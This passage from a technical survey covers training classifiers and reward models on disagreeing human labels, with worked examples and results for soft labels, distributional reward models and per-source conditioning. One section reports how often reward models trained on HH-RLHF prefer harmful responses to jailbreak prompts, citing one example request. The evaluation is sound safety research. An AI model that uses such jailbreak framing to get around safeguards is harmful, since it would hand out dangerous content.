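Shirali and colleagues raise the more basic objection that MaxMin's result can depend on something a company could never observe. Adding the same constant to all of one group's utilities doesn't affect that group's choices, but it can change which summary MaxMin selects. In the example, adding 1 to each of pool B's values means that pool A can't do better than pool B whatever the chatbot writes, so under MaxMin the chatbot always writes the quote. Adding 1 to each of pool A's values instead makes it always write the paraphrase. Neither change affects the ranking by average utility, because every summary's average rises by the same amount.

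They prove that this problem affects every rule except weighted averages. Suppose a rule $f$ combines the groups' utilities for an answer into one number, and its ranking of answers must stay the same whatever constants are chosen. Under mild conditions such as continuity, $f$ must then be a weighted sum plus a constant, or an increasing function of a weighted sum, which ranks the answers in the same order. They prefer equal weights for all people but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) supports averaging with a theorem that derives it from widely accepted axioms, but the theorem concerns preferences between gambles rather than between definite outcomes.

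The proof assumes that $f$ depends only on the utilities of the answer it is scoring. Shirali and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't apply to the Borda count, which also uses the alternatives. MaxMin could avoid the problem in a similar way by measuring each group's gain over the starting chatbot, since any constant added to a group's utilities would cancel out. If that chatbot wrote the three summaries equally often, both pools would start at 0.53 and MaxMin would choose the 29% mixture. If it always wrote the paraphrase, any move towards the quote would make pool B worse off, so MaxMin would change nothing. The target is then well defined, but it depends on the starting chatbot, and someone has to justify that choice.

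Averaging has a similar weakness, because the proof relies on one point of utility meaning the same for everyone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who chooses carelessly is indistinguishable from one who cares less, and so counts for less in the average. A rater who always makes the same choice could have a preference of any strength above some minimum. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish the zero point that MaxMin needs or the common unit that averaging needs for pools A and B. The company could ask raters to score how much each summary matters to them, but it would have to trust that both pools use the scale the same way.

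## Training a model to predict the spread of judgments

The company could train its models to predict how raters will divide, instead of deciding which raters to follow. A classifier would estimate the share of raters who would call a message harmful, and a reward model would estimate how much raters disagree about an answer's value. Neither model needs information about who gave each judgment.

### Soft labels and repeated labels

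The company can teach a classifier the split on quoted insults in two ways. With soft labels, it presents each message once, with a target of 0.4 harmful and 0.6 harmless. With repeated labels, it presents each message five times, so a quoted insult appears twice as "harmful" and three times as "harmless". If the model gives "harmful" a probability of $q$, its average loss over the five copies is

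$$\frac{2(-\ln q) + 3(-\ln(1-q))}{5} = -0.4\ln q - 0.6\ln(1-q)$$

The right-hand side is the soft-label loss, so both methods have their minimum at $q = 0.4$.

Repeating every message makes each pass through the data five times as long. The company can avoid this by keeping one copy of each message and drawing one of its labels at random before each pass. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the expected loss is again the same, because each label comes up as often as raters chose it.

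Individual training steps do differ between soft labels and randomly drawn ones. Suppose two of five raters label a quoted insult "harmful" and the model already predicts 0.4. The soft label doesn't change the score, but a randomly drawn "harmless" pushes it down by 0.4 units and a "harmful" pushes it up by 0.6. These pushes cancel on average, because "harmless" is drawn three times in five, but they add noise with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. There is no such noise for a message that all five raters label the same way.

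### Same minimum, different networks

To see whether the jitter matters, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They trained a network on 8,000 of them and measured its cross-entropy against the human labels on the rest. Cross-entropy was 0.505 with randomly drawn labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two. Accuracy was 86–87% with all three.

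The networks themselves differed. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. In the steepest direction, it was 242 after soft-label training and 105 after training on drawn labels. When the researchers moved the weights in a straight line from one solution to the other, they crossed a loss barrier about 2 units high, while the loss at either end was about 0.5. Two runs of the same method can also end up on opposite sides of a barrier, so the difference in curvature is better evidence. That difference doesn't seem to come from randomness itself, since taking each image's labels in a fixed rotation led to solutions as flat as those from drawn labels.

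The choice of method may matter more when each image has only a few labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated this by drawing a few of each image's labels. The table gives the cross-entropy against all the human labels, where lower is better.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | One random vote per pass | Votes in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
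| 50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Single votes did better every time, but with five runs per setting, none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The experiment also used only one dataset and one network. There is stronger evidence that the label has to keep changing. When the researchers drew a new label only every 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.50 to 0.67, probably because a network can memorise a label that stays the same for that long.

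### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy against the majority label can't tell a good forecast of the split from a bad one. Plank lists several measures that compare whole distributions, including cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Another is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares over all the classes:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

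The Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual distributions of labels runs from 0 to 2 for two classes. It is a standard measure in Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions in which teams predict how raters labelled shared datasets. The third competition used it for categorical labels and scored predictions of individual raters' labels by error rate.

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, proposed measures based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to a set. A quoted insult would belong to "harmful" to degree 0.4. The usual fuzzy definition of overlap takes the smaller of two degrees, which turns the ordinary F1 score into

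$$F_1^{\text{soft}} = \frac{2\sum_i\sum_c \min(p_{ic}, q_{ic})}{\sum_i\sum_c (p_{ic} + q_{ic})}$$

where $i$ runs over the items. If the shares for each item add up to 1, this equals one minus half the average Manhattan distance.

Here is how three forecasts for a quoted insult would score:

| Forecast for "harmful" | Matches majority label | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Manhattan distance | Soft F1 |
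|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | yes | 1.85 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 40% | yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | no | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Accuracy ranks the 60% forecast last, while all the other measures rank it above the confident 1% forecast. The choice of measure can also change the rankings in a competition. In EXIST 2023, which covered sexism in English and Spanish tweets, the team that came first when scored on single labels came 14th to 16th when scored on distributions.

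The distribution measures also have flaws. Cross-entropy becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that any rater chose. Manhattan distance can favour the majority's answer over the actual split when few people label each item. If the test set has one random rater per message, the correct forecast of 0.4 for quoted insults has an average distance of 0.96, while a forecast of 0 has a lower average of 0.80.

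To check whether a model is unsure about the same items as people are, researchers correlate the entropy of its predictions with the entropy of the human labels across items. None of the averages above shows this directly.

### What classifiers gain

Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 14 training methods, six datasets and six measures. Training on disaggregated labels or on soft labels did best across the measures. These two methods would be expected to perform similarly because their losses have the same minimum. Both beat training directly on the new fuzzy-set measures, even though those measures can serve as loss functions. The soft F1 score, calculated over all classes together, was among the best measures for evaluation.

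Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. They kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it, so that only the labels differed.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
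|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Harder images from CIFAR-10H | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the forecasts closer to the human split on every dataset, by 13% to 32%, but improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI. On that dataset, the correlation between the model's entropy and the raters' entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.28. This is still weak, so even the better model's entropy was only a rough guide to which items divide people.

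The benefit seems to be larger when the items are more ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a larger gain on an ambiguous image dataset than on MNIST, a set of mostly legible handwritten digits. The company should expect little change on the 900 messages its raters agree about.

### The cost on unanimous items

It might even do worse on them. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments.

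Different standards probably explain many of the disagreements between raters. The raters scored at least 95% on hidden test comments with clear answers, and they repeated their earlier label 93% of the time on 96 comments that came up twice. Yet one Moroccan rater called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels and on soft labels. On tests within a single dialect, soft labels reduced the average Manhattan distance between predictions and raters' judgments only from 0.508 to 0.486, and hardly changed how well the models predicted the majority label. That small average reduction combines larger changes in opposite directions. Across the eight combinations of model and test set, soft labels moved predictions closer to the raters' judgments on contested comments in seven, and further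 from them on unanimous comments in six.

A general loss of confidence would produce this pattern. Suppose a model raises its forecast from 5% to 20% for every comment that looks harmless. For a comment that one of three raters called sexist, the Manhattan distance falls from 0.57 to 0.27. For a comment that nobody called sexist, it rises from 0.10 to 0.40. A model that could recognise the contested comments, such as a filter that can spot a quoted insult, would reduce the first distance without increasing the second.

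These models mostly could not predict which comments raters would disagree on. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the soft-label models picked out the contested one 60–66% of the time, compared with 59–60% for a simple classifier based on word counts. On the Egyptian test set, soft-label AraBERT marked 56% of comments as contested when only 25% were. Random slips by the raters are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor predictions, because raters who repeat 93% of their labels would usually split on the same comments again. The models had only about 1,500 training comments per dialect, so more data might help.

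### Asking a language model how people will split

Instead of training a model, the company could ask a large language model how raters would vote. Bazaid and Zubiaga told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra that three Arabic-speaking annotators had judged a comment and asked how many had called it sexist. On the combined test set, its average distance from the real votes was 0.40, better than the 0.45 to 0.47 of the models trained on soft labels. It predicted what most raters would say well, but it was poor at predicting when they would disagree. It picked out the contested comment from a pair 60.1% of the time, about as often as the word-count classifier (60.0%).

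It also seemed to apply a convention of its own. When the prompt gave the raters' definition of sexism and asked for a plain verdict, it wrongly flagged as sexist 89 comments that both trained models classified correctly. Of these, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, and for 23 of those 35, all three raters had said "not sexist". Some smaller models couldn't do the task. Jais-2 answered "3" for almost every comment on the combined test, and most of Fanar's answers were numbers above 3.

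Training a language model on how people's answers were distributed can improve its predictions of how people will answer other questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on the share of people who chose each answer to Pew survey questions. He measured error by how far the predicted answers would have to move along the ordered options to match the real distribution. The trained model's error on unseen questions was 0.13, while the untrained model averaged 0.22 over the whole dataset, or 0.17 after its temperature was adjusted. Such training can have side effects, as a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost much of its ability to write creatively.

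### Reward models that predict a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so it can represent disagreement only by bringing two scores closer together. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in the 2023 paper where they proved the Borda result. This method gives each answer a range of possible scores and comes in two versions.

The first predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer and assumes that raters' scores follow a normal distribution. If a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the loss is

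$$-\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A lead of one point with both standard deviations at 1 gives a 76% chance that a rater prefers $a$. If $\sigma(a)$ rises to 3, the same lead gives only 62%.

The second version, the categorical model, predicts a probability for each score in a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. The chance that $a$ wins is the chance that a score drawn from $a$'s distribution is higher than one drawn from $b$'s, with ties counting half.

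Both versions draw the two scores independently, as if one rater had scored $a$ and a different rater $b$. This describes the company's raters poorly. In the example with three summaries, 60% of raters prefer the quote to the paraphrase, 60% prefer it to the omission, and everyone prefers the paraphrase to the omission. A mean-and-variance model that fits both 60% figures exactly can't predict more than 60% for the third comparison. It can't represent the fact that raters who dislike the quote still agree with the others that the paraphrase is better than the omission.

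### Helpful and harmless comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of comparisons made under two sets of instructions. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. When a reward model is trained on all of the comparisons, its input doesn't include which instructions the rater had, so the instructions are hidden context.

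The two sets conflict on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmful answer is often more "helpful" than a refusal. The researchers collected pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also checked how often each model agreed with raters about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

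| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

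The ordinary models show the conflict clearly. The one trained only on harmlessness nearly always preferred the safe response but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The one trained on the combined data was a compromise, and it preferred the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreaks.

To detect the conflict without using the instructions, the researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that the responses themselves explain:

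$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

With the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpful data and 0.77 for the harmless data, but 0.53 for the two together. The categorical model's values were lower (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) and also dropped for the combined data. A developer who had lost track of the instructions could take such a drop as a warning that the datasets follow different rules.

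The low-quantile rows show one way to use the predicted range. The researchers ranked responses by the score each would exceed 99% of the time, rather than by the mean. In the normal model this score is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$, so a wide spread lowers a response's rank considerably. One jailbreak prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the refusal ranked higher on the low quantile.

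The improvement comes from this cautious ranking. When responses were ranked by mean predicted score instead, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. Even the best result, 13.4%, is well above the 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness. When developers know which instructions applied, as they did here, they can train a separate model for each and combine them explicitly. The prompts and models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence of how easily anyone could jailbreak a current chatbot.

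### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

Later work has used both versions, including the distributional models that Zhang and colleagues used to detect disputed pairs. It has also added ensembles, which treat the differences between several reward models as the spread. Results for the mean-and-variance version have been mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the trouble to the loss. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a spread of 2 is large or small.

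Those two changes alone would not affect $r^2$ or a ranking by low quantile. With a single pair of answers, however, the data don't even show which answer divides people. If 60% of raters prefer the quote to the paraphrase, both of these solutions fit perfectly, with the paraphrase's mean set at 0:

| Standard deviation, quote | Standard deviation, paraphrase | Mean, quote | Low quantile, quote | Low quantile, paraphrase |
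|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −2.07 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −2.33 |

A cautious chatbot would choose the paraphrase in the first case and the quote in the second. If the dataset has only one pair per prompt, the model has to infer the spreads of judgments from patterns across prompts.

Fang and colleagues add information about single answers. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether it clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the probabilities of clearing each bar. Then

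$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put an answer above the low bar and 50% put it above the high one, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both about 1. For a quote that A raters love and B raters reject, those figures might be 62% and 58%. The standard deviation would then be almost 10, a clear sign that the raters are split into two camps, although a normal curve describes such a split poorly.

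Fang and colleagues took their anchors from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from human raters, so the anchors add another source with its own convention. When they trained on MultiPref with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without anchors and 75.9% for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary model trained on soft labels. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from the judge's knowledge, which the other models did not have.

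### What a 60/40 forecast leaves open

Suppose the company's model correctly predicts that 40% of raters will call each quoted insult harmful. The company still has to decide whether to hide these messages. A standard rule is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. If letting abuse through is twice as bad as hiding a harmless message, the filter should hide any message with more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful.

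That rule needs the probability that the message is harmful, but the forecast gives the share of raters who would say so. For an ambiguous message, the share may be a fair estimate of that probability. For a quoted insult, it measures only how many raters follow B's rule, so the filter would hide every report of abuse, as it did with the cautious threshold of 0.3. If the company replaced one B rater with an A rater, the forecast would fall to 20% and the filter would let all the reports through, although the messages had not changed.

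Ranking by a low quantile doesn't avoid the choice either, because it in effect gives a veto to whichever group dislikes an answer most. This favoured the raters who cared about harm on jailbreaks, as the developers wanted. It could also favour an unnecessary refusal when a harmless question sounds dangerous, though the experiment did not test such questions.

The company could use the forecast to send human moderators the messages that raters are likely to disagree about. But if the moderators follow the same mix of conventions as the raters, then until someone tells them which rule to apply, the decision on each quoted insult will depend on who reviews it.

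## Telling the model who gave the label

Source conditioning gives the model the identity of the rater or dataset behind each label, either as an input or through separate output layers. The model can then learn both pools' rules and apply whichever one the company selects, which a forecast of how raters will split doesn't allow.

If the model isn't told who gave each label, it can learn only the mixture of the two rules, and its average loss on quoted insults can't fall below 0.67. Telling it who gave the label allows the loss to fall to zero, and the model can still learn from all five raters what ordinary abuse looks like.

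There are four main designs:

| Design | Shared by all sources | Separate for each source | Labels each source needs | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the input | the whole network | a tag | fairly few, since everything else is shared | someone picks an existing tag or trains a new one |
| Separate layers | the lower layers | one or more layers | often 1,000 or more | needs a new layer and labels to train it |
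| Learned vector | the whole network | a short list of numbers | about 100 sentences for a rough fit | fit a new vector and leave the rest unchanged |
| Latent groups | sometimes the lower layers | nothing, but each group has its own output layer or model | a few per rater, if the groups are large | infer the group from the rater's choices or from the content |

A network also stores a tag as a list of learned numbers, so the tag and the learned vector differ mainly in where those numbers enter the network.

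### One sentence under two standards

Researchers have tried most of these designs on Chinese word segmentation. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so programs that analyse a sentence often start by dividing it into words. Linguists disagree about where some words end, and the large training collections, or corpora, follow different standards. *Adversarial Multi-Criteria Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2017) shows how two common corpora, the Penn Chinese Treebank (CTB) and Peking University's *People's Daily* corpus (PKU), would divide "Yao Ming reaches the final".

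| Standard | Segmentation | Words |
|---|---|---|
| CTB | 姚明 / 进入 / 总决赛 | 3 |
| PKU | 姚 / 明 / 进入 / 总 / 决赛 | 5 |

CTB keeps the full name together, while PKU separates the surname from the given name. PKU also splits the word for "final" in two.

Most programs label each character as the beginning (B), middle (M) or end (E) of a word, or as a single-character word (S). The CTB labels for this sentence are B E B E B M E and the PKU labels are S S B E S B E, so four of the seven characters get different labels.

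Segmentation is usually scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the program found. A perfect CTB segmentation of this sentence would score only 25% by PKU's standard, because the two segmentations share only the word "reaches". But the standards also agree on many boundaries. Both put one before the surname and another after the given name, and a model can learn those from either corpus.

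### Separate layers for each corpus

Chen and colleagues trained a joint model on eight corpora, which ranged from about 500,000 to 5.4 million words. It is built around LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time:

1. A shared table turns each character into a list of numbers.
2. One shared LSTM reads sentences from every corpus. Each corpus also has a private LSTM that reads only its own sentences.
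3. An output layer for corpus $m$ combines the shared features $h_i^{(s)}$ and the private features $h_i^{(m)}$ to score the four possible labels for character $i$:

$$s_i^{(m)} = W^{(m)} \begin{bmatrix} h_i^{(s)} \\ h_i^{(m)} \end{bmatrix} + b^{(m)}$$

The shared LSTM could still learn conventions specific to one corpus and apply them to the others. To discourage this, the researchers added a discriminator, a small network that predicts the corpus from the shared features. They trained the shared LSTM to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible.

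Separate models for each corpus had an average F1 of 94.14. The joint model reached 94.89, or 94.98 with the discriminator. On MSRA, a large corpus, joint training alone lowered the score slightly, from 95.84 to 95.74, but adding the discriminator raised it to 96.04. Joint training helped most with words missing from a corpus's own training data. The share of these that the model found rose from 68.4% to 74.6%.

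The shared layers also helped with a new source. The researchers trained them on the eight corpora, froze them, and used microblog posts to train only the parts private to the new source. F1 on the posts was 94.24, compared with 93.94 for a model trained on the posts alone. However, the new source had about 20,000 labelled sentences, far more than most individual raters could supply.

### A tag instead of extra layers

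He, Wu and colleagues (2017) removed the private layers in *Effective Neural Solution for Multi-Criteria Word Segmentation*. They added an artificial character naming the corpus at each end of every sentence and shared everything else. They took the idea from Google's translation system, where a similar marker specifies which language a single model should translate into. A user adds the PKU marker to segment a new sentence by PKU's standard.

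Joint training with tags improved the score on all eight corpora and raised the average from 95.08 to 95.73. That is higher than Chen and colleagues' average of 94.98, but He and colleagues also started with better separate models. The gain from joint training was 0.65 points with tags and 0.84 with private layers and the discriminator. These two experiments show that tags, a much simpler design, can achieve most of the gain, but not that they are better for sharing knowledge.

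Later researchers kept the tag and improved the network around it. Qiu, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *A Concise Model for Multi-Criteria Chinese Word Segmentation with Transformer Encoder*, used a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Ke, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Unified Multi-Criteria Chinese Word Segmentation with BERT*, started from BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of text. Their tagged model had an average score of 97.20. It scored higher on four of the five shared corpora than an earlier BERT model that had a separate output layer for each standard.

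These results are now mainly of historical interest. Chou, Lin and Kao (2023), in *Advancing Multi-Criteria Chinese Word Segmentation Through Criterion Classification and Denoising*, again used a simple hint in the input instead of complex private structures. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multi-Criteria Chinese Word Segmentation through Learning Sentence Representation*, reported the best F1 so far on six of nine benchmarks. Hao (2024), in *ERAS*, described scores on common benchmarks as close to 100%. *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025) suggests that inconsistency in word segmentation itself may be the remaining limit.

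Which standard to use is still an open question, despite high scores. *Parsing Through Boundaries in Chinese Word Segmentation* (2025) compares CTB and PKU segmentation, among other options, and notes that the choice affects any later grammatical analysis of the sentence.

### A learned vector for each corpus

Two standards can agree on one rule and differ on another. Ke and colleagues compare three standards on a sentence about the tennis player Li Na reaching a semi-final. MSRA keeps her name together, as CTB does, but splits "semi-final", as PKU does. A standard is therefore like a set of smaller rules, many of which other standards share.

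Gong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Switch-LSTMs for Multi-Criteria Chinese Word Segmentation*, built a model around this idea. It has four LSTMs, all shared, and a vector of 20 learned numbers for each corpus. At each character $t$, a switch uses the corpus vector, the character and the state of each LSTM to calculate a weight $a_{t,k}$ for LSTM $k$. The model then combines their outputs $s_{t,k}$:

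$$h_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{t,k}\, s_{t,k}$$

A corpus can thus rely on one LSTM for names and another for compound words.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much worse a model performs when it isn't told where each sentence came from. They did this by training an ordinary LSTM model on all eight corpora pooled together.

| Model | How it knows the corpus | Average F1, separate training | Average F1, joint training |
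|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM (Gong and colleagues) | it doesn't | 94.14 | 92.27 |
| Chen and colleagues | private layers, with discriminator | 94.14 | 94.98 |
| He and colleagues | tag | 95.08 | 95.73 |
| Switch-LSTMs (Gong and colleagues) | learned vector | 94.76 | 96.12 |
| Qiu and colleagues | tag | – | 96.87 |
| Ke and colleagues | tag | – | 97.20 |

Models trained on pooled data without source information did worse than models trained separately, even though each pooled model saw several times as much data. When Gong and colleagues removed only the corpus vector from their model, its average score fell by 3.3 points. So the benefit of joint training depended on telling the model which standard to follow.

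They also tested the model on a new standard. They trained it on seven corpora, froze it, and fitted only a new vector to 100 sentences from the eighth. The average F1 was 91.82, while an ordinary model trained from scratch on the same 100 sentences reached 74.82. This comparison overstates the new vector's contribution, because the model had already learned a lot about Chinese words from the seven corpora. A fairer test would apply one of the seven existing vectors to the new corpus. Fitting the vector to 1,000 sentences raised the score only to 92.76, perhaps because the vector's 20 numbers can recombine rules the model had already learned but can't add a new one.

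### An output layer for each rater

The same designs work for individual raters, but a rater supplies far fewer labels than a corpus. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used 27,665 social media posts. About three of 18 raters marked each post as hate speech or not, and each rater labelled about 4,800 posts on average.

Majority labels from such data can be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three of the company's five raters, chosen at random, label each quoted insult. Three of the ten possible trios include both B raters, so 30% of the majority labels will be "harmful". A model trained only on the majority labels has no way to predict which ones. A model with an output for each rater can instead learn five consistent rules and take the majority of its five predictions, which is always "harmless".

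Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared four models based on BERT. The models with an output for each rater predicted the majority label by a vote over all 18 outputs.

| Model | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on majority labels | 57.32 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble: a separate model for each rater | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
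| Multi-label: one layer with 18 outputs | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task: an output layer for each rater | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

The ensemble did worst on the majority label, probably because each of its models learned only from the posts that one rater had labeled. The multi-task model did best and took barely longer to train than the baseline.

Part of the multi-task model's advantage may come from how readily each model flags a post. The baseline found 69% of hateful posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful. The multi-task model found 60%, and 59% of its flags were right. A stricter threshold might have improved the baseline's F1. The gap between the multi-task and multi-label models is puzzling, because both give each rater a separate set of weights on the same shared features. It may come from training details.

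This design can perform worse when some raters supply few labels. In a second dataset, 82 raters marked emotions in Reddit posts, and 29 of them supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels each. The multi-task model scored higher than the baseline on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped those 29 raters, it scored higher on four, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. The number of positive labels matters more than the total. Raters marked only 1.6% of posts as showing fear, so a rater with 1,000 labels would have marked fear in about 16 posts.

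### Using rater outputs to predict disagreement

If a model can predict each rater's label, comparing the predictions should show which items the raters will disagree on. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that the spread of their 18 predictions matched the raters' actual disagreement better than the baseline's confidence did. But a model they trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well.

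Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues got much worse results from rater outputs in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025). Their raters read short arguments and marked which human values each one appealed to, such as achievement or personal security. The researchers selected four raters and eight values, and counted an argument as disputed on a value if the raters' labels differed.

| Method | F1 at flagging disputed arguments |
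|---|---|
| Separate BERT model for each rater | 0.36 |
| Shared BERT model, output layer for each rater | 0.25 |
| Shared BERT model, rater's ID in the input | 0.32 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| BERT trained to predict disagreement directly | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict disagreement directly | 0.80 |

Small errors add up when a method compares several predictions. If each of four predictions is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the method will wrongly predict a dispute on about 34% of the arguments where all four raters agree.

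Still, a score below random guessing is suspicious. Random guesses should score higher for values that raters dispute more often, yet the random baseline's scores hardly varied with the share of disputed arguments, while the scores of the methods that predicted each rater's labels did vary. The researchers had also balanced the data for direct prediction by paraphrasing examples, which they couldn't do for the other methods, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Even so, a company that only wants to find divisive messages probably doesn't need to model each rater.

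### Groups without names

Some datasets don't record who gave each judgment, or have too few judgments per rater to train a separate output for each one. A model can then learn a small number of latent groups, which are groups that nobody has labelled in the data.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tried this for robot control. Raters watched pairs of short simulated movements and chose the better one. The reward model has four experts, each of which scores a movement, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets. For a movement $x$, the score is

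$$r(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(x)\, r_k(x)$$

where $r_k$ is the score from expert $k$ and the router's weights $g_k$ add up to 1. An extra penalty keeps the router from sending everything to one expert.

The researchers used each reward model to train a robot controller and measured how well the controller did its task.

| Tasks | Raters | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 100 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
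| Mazes | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Handling objects | 10 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Yuan and colleagues varied the number of raters on the first set of tasks while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They found that the advantage of four experts was negligible with 10 raters and large with 100, and concluded that the experts capture different preferences.

However, the router's only input is the movement, so the model gives each movement one score for all raters, as an ordinary reward model does. If one rater prefers a fast gait and another a steady one, the model can't predict that they will choose differently between the same two movements. The Borda result still applies to it, although its extra capacity may help it fit the average of many raters. Comparing it with a single expert that has as many parameters as the four combined would show how much of the gain comes from capacity, but Yuan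 and colleagues don't report that comparison.

A model can represent opposite choices only if it groups raters by what they chose, as MaxMin-RLHF does. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) did this with 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed and 20 technical. They described each rater by the average content and length of the answers that rater chose, sorted the raters into three clusters, and trained a reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

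The simulation had only 971 comparisons, and its single reward model did worse than chance, so the size of the improvement means little. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had designed the groups to differ. The method can't assign a new rater to a group until that rater has made some choices.

### When each source labels different content

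A tag works only if the model can tell the source's rule apart from the kind of content the source labels. Suppose pool A labels only private chats and pool B labels only forum posts. Every quoted insult is then labeled "harmless" in a chat and "harmful" on the forum. Either the tag or the platform would explain these labels perfectly, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Let $t$ be 1 for B's tag and 0 for A's, and let $f$ be 1 for a forum post and 0 for a chat. A simple model might score a quoted insult as

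$$-4 + w_t\, t + w_f\, f$$

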